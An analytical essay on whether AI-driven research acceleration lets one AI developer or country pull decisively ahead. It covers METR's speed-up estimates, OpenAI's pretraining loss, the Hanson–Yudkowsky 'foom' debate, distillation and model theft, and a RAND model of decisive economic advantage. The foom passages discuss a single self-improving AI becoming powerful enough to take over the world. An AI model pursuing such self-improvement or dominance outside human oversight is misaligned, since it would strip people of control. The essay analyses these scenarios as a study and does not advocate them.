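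That claim depends partly on the success rate he chose. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so the length at which they succeed half the time is probably around two hours, many times longer than 16 minutes. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October was well above their rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could handle at that lower success rate had more than doubled in seven months. If success keeps falling by about 11 percentage points each time tasks double in length, that task length had roughly quadrupled. METR's trend would predict about a threefold increase.

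This calculation is crude, and the choice of delegated tasks could distort it. But it suggests that agents are improving quickly at long tasks they often fail, while becoming reliable more slowly. A developer's researchers can benefit from an agent that fails half the time if they can check its work with little effort, but the developer needs one that rarely fails if it wants to remove people from the process.

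So Naam's evidence is stronger against early dates for full automation than against METR's estimate of the current pace, since Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast with agents that still need frequent correction. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up, and leave open how much came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but spending also includes staff, data and chips for experiments.

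METR acknowledges that its index favours tasks with checkable answers and may overstate broader progress. But it has also seen cases in which the index grew more slowly than AI's effect on real work.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Another drawback of benchmarks for tracking progress over years is that models eventually get nearly everything right. OpenAI therefore also tracks how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports this measure for models going back to GPT-3.5. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of the training data.

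At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the right token.

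Small reductions in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, a typical probability of 47%. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss series for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the new rate continued, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months.

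The loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's AI is improving seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

"Seven times as fast" also compares 2026 with a very low baseline, a long period in which pretraining had nearly stalled. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 reduced the loss by about 0.08, which is more than the first line shows for the three years or so before the break. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through reasoning and other later training.

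The comparison is also uncertain because no model can reduce the loss to zero. Nobody's code is completely predictable, and Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know the lowest possible loss. A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 removes a sixth of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.50, but a third if it is 0.65. Equal steps on the graph may therefore represent larger and larger improvements, so the comparison could understate recent progress as well as overstate it.

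Toby Ord has a more basic worry, that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of test text. He adds that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this.

The change could matter because the loss is an average per token. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict. If tokens were 5% longer, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Real progress after GPT-4 could then look like a standstill, and the later acceleration would look sharper than it was. But this would not explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer or its test again.

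### Two different explanations

In a footnote, OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. He adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a history that fits the footnote. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its research continued and its supply of chips grew. It then solved the problem and applied the accumulated improvements together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is almost exactly when the METR line bends. In gw's account, OpenAI could then make several larger training runs in quick succession because it had chips to spare. gw doesn't claim to have proved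 this, but argues that METR should have included it among the possible explanations.

METR's attribution for Anthropic is nearly the reverse, giving most of the credit to AI and none to faster growth in training compute. Both attributions could be right, because OpenAI's footnote concerns pretraining, which depends on large runs and research begun years earlier, while Anthropic's index also reflects later stages of training, where agents can test many small changes quickly. METR's 80% figure is also for October 2026, by which time OpenAI was getting more help from AI too.

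A competitor can expect OpenAI's progress in pretraining to slow if it came from using up a backlog of ideas and chips, but it may not slow if AI is now finding the improvements. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, by analogy with mathematics, where progress came suddenly. He acknowledges that research on training depends more on experiments, so a shortage of chips to run them may make the analogy too optimistic.

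### Why a doubled pace doesn't reveal r

A company planning for the next year can use an estimate of the current pace directly. Whether the pace will keep rising without more chips depends on r, the returns to research effort. A faster pace can occur whether r is above or below 1.

Suppose, in the growth model, that a developer's pace doubles over a year in which its software becomes 16 times as efficient, and that λ is 0.5. Its research input must have grown about 12-fold if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises slowly (β = 0.2), or about 110-fold if it rises quickly (β = 0.6). r, taken as λ/β, is 2.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. An outsider who saw only the doubled pace could not tell which case applied.

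Estimating r still requires a figure for the growth in research input, which is very hard to estimate because of the disagreement over AI's contribution. An analyst who assumed that agents make staff 12 times as productive would get a much lower r than one who inferred a gain of two-thirds from OpenAI's survey, because the first would divide the same progress by far more effort.

The available measures of progress are also unsuitable for estimating r, which concerns gains in software efficiency. Index scores and pretraining loss both improve when a company uses more chips, and neither company held its supply of chips fixed. METR did see Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount and compute, from which someone could attempt a better estimate, but even a full set of records would cover only about a year of heavy AI use.

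## How rivals catch up, and what could stop them

A developer whose research keeps speeding up won't necessarily leave its rivals behind, because they may learn most of what it learns. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011, and both exchanges are in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They used "foom" to mean a single AI improving itself until it is far ahead of everything else. Yudkowsky's definition, as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, gives a timescale of weeks or hours. Hanson put the chance of one AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

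### Hanson's imaginary tool company

Hanson asked his readers to judge the business plan of UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another. It plans to spend millions improving them, selling a few minor patents but keeping the important advances to itself, until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Even a tiny chance of such a large gain might justify investing, and Hanson asked what it would take to show that UberTool had that chance.

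The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The team's tools had not made it dramatically more productive, even at improving tools.

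Hanson thinks the team lacked thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He argues that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, so a company that shuts itself off has to make all of them alone, while one that trades ideas and follows common standards gets most of them from others. He adds that the three great accelerations in history, which came with the first humans, farming and industry, each spread their gains more evenly than the last, mainly because information leaked more easily. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he still considered a sudden takeoff by one system unlikely because innovation rarely comes in a few large lumps.

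Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools helped his staff but didn't make them much better at inventing, whereas when an AI improves AI, each gain improves the system doing the inventing. His central premise is that a project could gain more from this feedback than from learning from others in the same time.

Yudkowsky compares this with national economies. When he wrote, China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by about 3%, even though the most advanced country should pull away from the rest if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. China grew faster because it could cheaply import what other countries had already worked out. Humanity's ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because a useful mutation in one species could not spread to the other. On this view, the leader pulls away if it gains a lot from its own discoveries and few of them reach anyone else.

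Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought leaks affect how far the best firm gets ahead of its competitors. Hanson listed other factors too, including shared standards, unequal resources and early wins that make later ones easier. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added a few items, such as how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether AI projects could use one another's discoveries. Yudkowsky expected AI designs to differ so much that an AI would find it easier to relearn something from data than to import it from another AI. Hanson expected AI to converge on a few standards after a confusing variety of early designs, as most technologies do. Hanson's prediction has held up better, since the leading developers now train broadly similar models in similar ways. However, he also hoped that Cyc, a large collection of hand-written facts,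 would become a shared foundation, and it did not. By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved somewhat towards Hanson's view, partly because open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing their methods.

Yudkowsky's other argument holds however similar the designs are. If a discovery gave its finder superintelligence five seconds later, a rival would have to make the same discovery within those five seconds to keep up. He calls the example too extreme to be plausible, but the argument also applies at slower speeds. Even a rival that is good at copying can be too late if the leader exploits the discovery before the copy is ready.

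Hanson was also arguing against a much larger gain in capability than most competitors need to fear. He estimated that an AI would have to become about 10^20 times more capable to take over the world, and he understood Yudkowsky to mean that this could happen in roughly a week. Yudkowsky rejected that combination of size and speed, and said a two-year takeoff would support his argument just as well.

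### How far behind followers have been

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a version of which METR used at Anthropic, gives a rough measure of how quickly rivals catch up. Epoch AI published dated scores for models released up to 17 December 2025. These scores show how many months passed between an OpenAI release and the first model from another developer to match or beat its score. The same method works for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

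| OpenAI model | Released | Another developer matched it after | An open-weight model matched it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 12 months (Anthropic) | 16 months (Meta) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 4 months (DeepSeek) | 4 months (DeepSeek) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 4 months (Google) | 7 months (Alibaba) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 3 months (xAI) | Not matched after 8 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 months (Google) | Not matched after 4 months |

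By this measure, the nearest rival was three or four months behind in 2025, and the best open-weight model was at least seven months behind. Scores at the end of the year give a similar estimate of the open-weight lag. The best closed model was almost 9 points ahead, which is between seven and eight months of progress at 14 points a year.

These lags are uncertain by about two months either way, because the margins of error on the scores are typically two or three points. Google and Anthropic, for example, took seven months to pass o3, but both had come within a point of it earlier. The lag also depends on the starting model, since a record is easier to match if OpenAI set it by a narrow margin.

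The figures are also a year old. The best open-weight models still come from Chinese developers and remain some months behind. On the public leaderboard that Raman and colleagues studied, followers kept closing in on the leader until September 2026. Both sources cover only models that outsiders can test, so they measure the lag between releases. The lag between developers' internal models could be longer or shorter.

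Still, the table is evidence for Hanson's side, because the followers did not fall further behind when progress sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and over the same period the nearest rival's lag fell from about a year to a few months. But much of that acceleration came with reasoning models, which several companies could adopt at about the same time. A company that sped up by using AI it kept to itself might be harder to catch.

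### From published papers to stolen models

Publication spreads a method fastest, since every competitor can read it on the same day. A competitor then has to reproduce the result and train a model with it, which can take months. AI could shorten the reproduction step by reading the paper and running the tests. But a company can keep a method from spreading this way by not publishing it, and it has the strongest reason to do so when the method is valuable.

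Even without a paper, a product launch shows competitors what is possible and gives them something to test. Tom Davidson, who built the takeoff simulation with Houlden, thinks OpenAI did more to spread the ideas behind o1 by selling and publicising it than spies or hackers did, though he isn't sure. Four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek's R1 passed it on Epoch AI's index.

When researchers change jobs, they take knowledge that nobody has written down, including what their old employer tried and abandoned. Recruiting someone can take months, and AI does little to shorten a notice period or a contract negotiation. In a takeoff, the knowledge could be obsolete before the researcher starts the new job. And if AI agents do most of the research, few people may understand the newest methods well enough to take them to a rival.

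Followers can also make discoveries themselves. How long this takes depends on their own researchers and chips, and on how much their own AI can speed up the work. This route is the hardest to block, but it may be slow. If Gan's inference is right, copying supplies about four-fifths of a follower's initial progress, so a follower limited to its own research would at first advance at about a fifth of the speed.

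Computing power can make up for some missing ideas. Many observers believe that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, the open-weight model that caught up with GPT-4, were trained with unusually large amounts of it to compensate for less efficient methods. A follower that waits needs less computing power. With a fourfold yearly gain in software efficiency, a model that needed 100,000 chips one year needs 25,000 the next, provided the follower knows the new methods. A follower that can rent chips needs only a contract, but building a data centre takes much longer, and AI can't yet speed up construction much.

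Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the leader's model many problems and trains its own model to give similar answers, which spares it much of the leader's trial and error. The follower can begin on the day the leader releases a model and can start from a model it already has, so distillation may take weeks rather than the months of a full training run. AI would probably make it faster still, since agents can write the problems and discard bad answers, and a better model gives better answers to learn from.

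A follower that distills a leader's released model learns only from the model's answers, which don't reveal how the leader trained it or what the leader plans to do next. Distillation may give the follower a similar product and a better research assistant, but not the methods needed to build the next generation of models.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July 2026.

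In the same Reuters report, an unnamed American official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each account suits the people giving it. Epoch AI's dates can't show which is right, because a model could match o1 after seven months whether its makers copied answers or did their own research. If the official is right, though, Chinese developers should fall behind when American companies restrict access to their best models. If distillation is only one factor, restrictions would cost the American companies sales and slow their competitors much less.

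Theft could close the gap fastest. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them can run the whole system as soon as they have enough chips. The atomic bomb was harder to copy. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to turn what they learned into factories and a working weapon. But the faster the leader improves its own models, the sooner a thief with a stolen one falls behind again.

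### Whether copying can keep up with invention

Ways of catching up that depend on people, such as leaks and spying, might not get any faster during a takeoff. In 2019, Kokotajlo asked whether one project could still get far enough ahead to dominate the others if AI brought change 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution. He reasoned that employees would still be human and would work in much the same kinds of organisation, over much the same internet. He therefore expected leaks and successful spying to become only slightly more frequent while research became many times faster. The leader could then make progress that would ordinarily take years before a secret got out. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project would get a decisive lead under these conditions.

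Secrecy might protect an AI company's lead even though it failed to protect Britain's early industrial technology. Spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out British plans and expertise, but Kokotajlo argues in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that they had an entire economy to steal from and decades to do it. An AI company would have to protect ideas inside one organisation, and only for a few months or years.

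Kokotajlo's revised example in the review shows how a head start can shrink. The leading project discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public sources that everyone can use. If it gains 100 ideas a year, its rivals gain only the 90 public ones, so a stock of 45 secret ideas puts them six months behind. If everything happens ten times as fast, the rivals gain 900 ideas a year, and the same 45 secrets put them only 18 days behind. The project would then need 450 secrets to regain a six-month lead, which would take about four years at 100 new secrets a year.

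So a project that relies mostly on public ideas has trouble keeping its lead, even if nothing leaks. Kokotajlo still thinks that if a company did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, it would probably be far enough ahead to dominate. He doesn't derive the 30% figure, and nobody has measured how much of the progress at today's leading developers comes from secrets.

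The example also assumes that research speeds up for everyone, which may not hold if the AI behind the speed-up is unreleased, as Anthropic's newest models were. If only the leader's research speeds up, the rivals still gain 90 ideas a year, but the leader accumulates secrets far too fast for them to catch up.

Davidson disagreed with Kokotajlo about leaks in a later exchange about countries in an AI-driven economic boom. He saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying. Someone who copies a product starts with clues, such as the product itself or a public demonstration, and can use AI to work out the rest. He agreed that spying and hacking would become harder, but thought they were only a small part of how technology spreads.

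Kokotajlo replied that Davidson was imagining equally good AI on both sides. A follower six months behind would have to copy with weaker AI, and by the time it finished, the product would probably be obsolete. Suppose that copying a product takes a competitor's staff six months today, and that the leader is moving at ten times the ordinary pace:

| How much AI speeds up the follower's copying | Time to copy | Leader's progress in that time, at the ordinary pace |
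|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6 months | 5 years |
| 3 times | 2 months | 20 months |
| 10 times | 18 days | 6 months |

The follower is worse off than it is now in every row except the last. Davidson accepted that in a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a follower using AI six months behind the leader's could be too slow at copying. But he expected the follower to get AI about as good as the leader's once the leader's software gains ran out.

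A follower might also be able to use the leader's AI to copy the leader's products. Davidson points out that if two developers are closely matched, competition could push them to sell access for a wide range of work, including such copying. He therefore thinks stopping the spread of technology would require a large, coordinated effort, such as a determined attempt by a US-led bloc of countries. A company that would profit from selling abroad has no reason of its own to limit its sales for the bloc's sake.

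He makes an exception for a single company with no close competitor. It wouldn't need to coordinate with anyone, and it would have a strong incentive to stop customers from using its AI to copy technology the company had developed. At the end of 2025 the nearest rival was three or four months behind, so no developer was clearly in that position, but a takeoff could put one there.

The followers could respond by pooling their research. Kokotajlo doubted in 2019 that this would work, because a coalition has to keep its discoveries from the leader and each new member might leak them. Christiano thought the leader would have the problem, because a company that refused to trade would lose access to other companies' private innovations and the equipment it needed from them. Hanson lists the same consideration, since a winner that depends on its suppliers has to share its gains with them.

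### Keeping the best model in-house

A developer can prevent distillation of a model by not letting outsiders use it. The developer can still use the model for its own research, so the feedback that Yudkowsky described continues, but competitors have no outputs to copy and can't see how good the model is. During METR's study, Anthropic had three finished models that outsiders couldn't use, though companies also hold models back for safety testing and other reasons unrelated to secrecy.

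A developer can slow distillation by delaying the release of its models, even if it eventually releases all of them. Suppose the leader uses each new model privately for three months and a follower then needs two months to distil it. The follower is always at least five months behind the leader's best system. At ten times the ordinary pace, that is more than four years of ordinary progress. The gap visible in the market would be only two months, because the leader's newest models would not yet be on sale.

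How much a leader loses by delaying a release depends on how close its rivals are. A leader that is six months ahead and waits three months still sells the best product, provided its rival releases models as soon as they are ready. If the rival is only three months behind, the same delay uses up the whole lead, and customers can get an equally good model elsewhere. A firm therefore loses less by hiding a large lead than a small one, so outsiders are more likely to underestimate a large lead.

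Keeping a model private for years would be much more expensive. In 2019 Kokotajlo thought a company could use investors' money to do this, as DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year for its parent company. Critics replied that if AI made the economy grow much faster, AI research would absorb a large share of the world's spending, and no company could pay for its part without selling something. Kokotajlo largely accepted this. Companies that sold their AI would have more money for research each year, and a company that kept everything secret would fall behind. He thought a government could avoid the problem by taxing the whole AI industry to pay for its own secret project.

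A company can also earn money from an AI without giving away its methods. Google has sold the benefits of its search technology for decades while keeping its ranking methods secret. This works less well for a language model, because competitors can use its answers to distil it. The company could instead sell a weaker model and keep the best one, or use the best one to develop software or medicines to sell. Customers would see new products appear unusually quickly, but competitors would be unable to distil the best model.

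## When a temporary lead becomes lasting

A company that keeps its best model private can still sell what the model produces and spend the proceeds on more chips. If that spending improved its AI faster than copying improved its rivals' AI, the company could stay ahead even after its secrets got out. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models when this would happen.

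Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that widens through economic feedback until the follower cannot restore balance. The direction of the gap matters more than its size, so a leader that is barely ahead may have this advantage, while one that is far ahead does not if the gap is closing.

### A leader, a follower and four gaps

Sytsma models two economies. The leader may have better technology, use AI more widely (deployment), own more chips and data centres (hardware), and own more machines and buildings of other kinds (capital). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality and about 0.7 means the leader has twice as much. The technology gap, T, changes according to this equation, where D and H are the gaps in deployment and hardware:

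yearly change in T = φ + λT + β × min(D, H)

The term φ is a temporary boost that lasts 3 to 24 months in the simulations and then fades. The term β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely. Sytsma multiplies β by the smaller of D and H because the leader can't learn from AI it lacks the chips to run.

λ determines what the technology gap does by itself. If λ is negative, copying closes the gap. If it is positive, better AI helps the leader improve AI, and a larger gap grows faster. Suppose the boost has ended, the leader's technology is 28% better (a T of 0.25) and nothing else differs:

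| λ | Leader's technology relative to the follower's after 20 years |
|---|---|
| −0.14 | 1.5% better |
| 0 | 28% better |
| 0.10 | 6 times as good |
| 0.15 | 150 times as good |
| 0.20 | 850,000 times as good |

Capital matters less because slow investment delays the income gap but can't stop a technology gap from widening. Investment responds to better technology at once in half the simulations and gradually in the other half.

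### Three ways for the gap to widen

Self-improving technology is enough by itself. Within the ranges Sytsma uses, the gap widens whenever λ is above zero, whatever the other values are.

Learning from deployment can widen the gap even if λ is negative. Better AI attracts more use, and more use supplies data and experience that improve the AI. If ρ measures how strongly technology affects deployment, the gap widens despite copying when β × ρ is greater than the product of the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would close by themselves. If each gap would close at 20% a year, that product is 0.04, so it is enough for β and ρ to both be slightly above 0.2.

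But wider use needs more chips, and a leader that runs short of them has to pay for more. Reinvested income then becomes the important loop. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, uses more AI, learns from it and earns more again. If the technology and hardware gaps would close by themselves at rates *a* and *b*, and μ is the strength of the effect of income on hardware, the gap widens when:

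β × μ > *a* × (*b* − μ)

Suppose *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2. If μ is 0.05, the loop works when β is above 0.3, but if μ is 0.01, β would have to exceed 1.9, almost twice the highest value Sytsma considers. A shortage of chips therefore protects the follower only if the leader reinvests too little to overcome it.

### What happened in the simulations

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. These are the results for the shortest and longest initial boosts:

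| Initial boost | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

For the gap to reach 100-fold in 20 years, the leader's income has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. A longer boost made a gap this large more common, but it hardly affected how often the gap closed, which depends on the feedback.

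The gap reached 100-fold in 2,024 runs, and self-improving technology was present in 1,942 (96%) of them. Reinvested income drove another 80 and learning from deployment only 2, mainly because growing deployment usually ran into the hardware limit. The runs with self-improving technology took about ten years on average. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that the fastest took about three years and the median for the other runs was about 14.5 years.

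Sytsma also tested whether the follower could respond once the leader's income was five times its own. A policy of "full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips and supply chains and slows its research. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI.

| Follower's policy | 100-fold gap avoided, with self-improving technology | 100-fold gap avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|
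| Denial, medium strength | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, medium strength | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Where strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving technology and 6.9 years without it.

These failures occur partly because the policy starts late and partly because it reduces λ too little. Strong denial lowers λ by 0.06, but λ can be as high as 0.5, so in most of the self-improving runs the technology gap continues to add to its own growth after the policy begins. A policy that reduced λ more might work better, if any government could carry it out. The success rates without self-improvement come from only about 80 runs.

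### What the percentages depend on

These percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ. The draws are spread evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs (62.5%) assume self-reinforcing technology, which means the gap must widen. Of those runs, 78% reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. A reader who gave self-reinforcement a one-in-five chance, and accepted everything else, would expect a 100-fold gap about 20% of the time instead of 51%.

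The top of the range for λ assumes that the leader automates AI research and the follower does not. Software efficiency doubles about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automation makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress improves the technology that matters to the economy, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives copying. These figures give 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

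However, 0.53 is the speed at which the gap would grow, not λ, which measures how much faster the gap grows when it is already larger. At a constant speed of 0.53 a year, the technology gap would still reach 100-fold in about nine years, but only if the follower did not automate its own research in that time. A rival a few months behind would probably automate its research much sooner.

The model also keeps λ constant for 20 years. With λ at 0.5, the leader in the earlier example would end up ahead by a factor with more than 2,000 digits. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size. That limit could still be above 100-fold, so this objection weakens the longer forecasts more than the claim that a large gap could open.

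"Decisive" can also describe a small lead. In the runs where the gap was widening but had not reached 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. Most businesses could survive if a competitor took two decades to earn 30% more than they did.

The simulations identify the feedback loops to look for, but they provide little information about how likely a decisive economic advantage is. The evidence for β and ρ is especially weak. Sytsma tries every value from 0 to 1 because nobody has measured either for AI at this level.

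### From economies to companies

An AI developer may learn too little from its customers for deployment to make its lead last. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that user data is no longer central to improving models, because developers now rely more on practice problems with checkable answers. A follower can build these without a large customer base, although customers may still show a developer which problems are worth practising.

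Goldstein and Salib add that high training costs don't keep followers out of the market, because matching today's best model costs far less six months later. That argument is weaker in a rapid takeoff, when six months is a large gap.

The income route also works differently because AI companies can buy hardware with investors' money. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus for the company's planned share sale, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $131 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. A follower with little income can also raise money if investors believe it will catch up. If they stop believing that, the leader's hardware advantage could grow much faster than its income.

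Sytsma's leader buys its own hardware with its extra income, whereas AI companies often rent computing from one another. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion, over terms extending into 2029, for computing from SpaceX's AI business, which develops the competing model Grok. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports another risk from Anthropic's prospectus, that cloud companies with their own AI models could favour those models in pricing or access to computing. A leader that depends on competitors for computing gives them income and bargaining power.

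Shared suppliers help followers only while there is capacity left to rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. But if OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20% of that supply between them and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. A follower could then have plenty of money and still find few chips. This seems the most plausible way for a company to turn income into a lasting lead, though it favours two companies rather than one.

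Long contracts secure that capacity, but they can also ruin the company that signs them. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and it must pay even if business is poor, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If a competitor released a clearly better model, Anthropic could lose much of that revenue and still owe the payments. Unlike an economy, which becomes relatively poorer when it falls behind, a company can go bankrupt.

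A company can also lose its researchers or get a new owner. In 2025, Meta offered leading AI researchers enormous pay packages. By May 2026, Grok's developer, xAI, had become part of SpaceX. Such a merger can give a follower a much richer owner at once, whereas Sytsma's follower has to catch up gradually by investing and copying.

Governments can also interrupt a leading firm's growth, whereas Sytsma's leader answers to no higher authority. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that the US Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on two Anthropic models in late June 2026, after a dispute of several months during which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

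Self-improving technology is less exposed to these limits because a company can keep most of the improvement loop in-house. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as presenting recursive self-improvement as the company's core plan and warning that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Sytsma assumes that AI works reliably, but Anthropic warns in the prospectus that models could pass flaws on to their successors and that these flaws would be hard to detect or correct, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A leader that had to stop and repair several generations of models could lose a lead of a few months.

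### Could one company outgrow the world?

The earlier calculation about one company's capital comes from a Forethought article by Tom Davidson. In it, he first asks whether a country could come to produce most of the world's output without conquering anyone. Today, growth is roughly exponential, so two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. If AI and robots could do all work, countries could turn output into more labour, and growth might speed up as an economy got larger.

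Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − *k*Y₀*t*), in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one economy starts twice as large as another, so it initially grows 2% a year while the smaller one grows 1%. After 40 years it is six times as large as the smaller one, and after 49 years it is 51 times as large. The smaller economy follows the same path 50 years later, so accelerating growth has again turned a fixed head start into a widening gap in size.

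Trade among other countries weakens the argument that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the countries producing the rest traded freely with one another, they would form the larger and faster-growing economy. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks this is possible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%.

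No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output. Davidson imagines a threefold fall on both sides, which would leave their relative sizes unchanged. If output then doubled at least once a year, a leader might accept that loss. Another worry is that a group with 51% of the world economy could exclude the other 49%, and then a majority of the group could exclude the rest. Davidson thinks a government could stop its own economy from splitting in this way.

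Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and competing American AI companies would earn more by selling to them. German factories, for example, could use American AI to build advanced robots in Germany. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

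A country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming energy in space. The sun puts out more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of the world economy might claim 90% of the energy in space and keep it after losing its technical lead.

A company could block copying more easily than a country could, but it starts with a far smaller share of the world economy. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $100 billion a year, roughly one-thousandth of the world economy. Davidson suggests that a company might secure a monopoly on frontier AI by first automating its research and then buying most of the world's AI chips.

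In a 2026 interview with Forethought, the physicist Damon Binder estimated that an economy with free labour could double about once a year. At that rate, the company in the earlier calculation would need almost nine years, rather than nine months, to grow its $1 trillion of physical capital past the rest of the world's $400 trillion, even if the world's capital did not grow. It would therefore need either much faster doubling or a monopoly lasting most of a decade.

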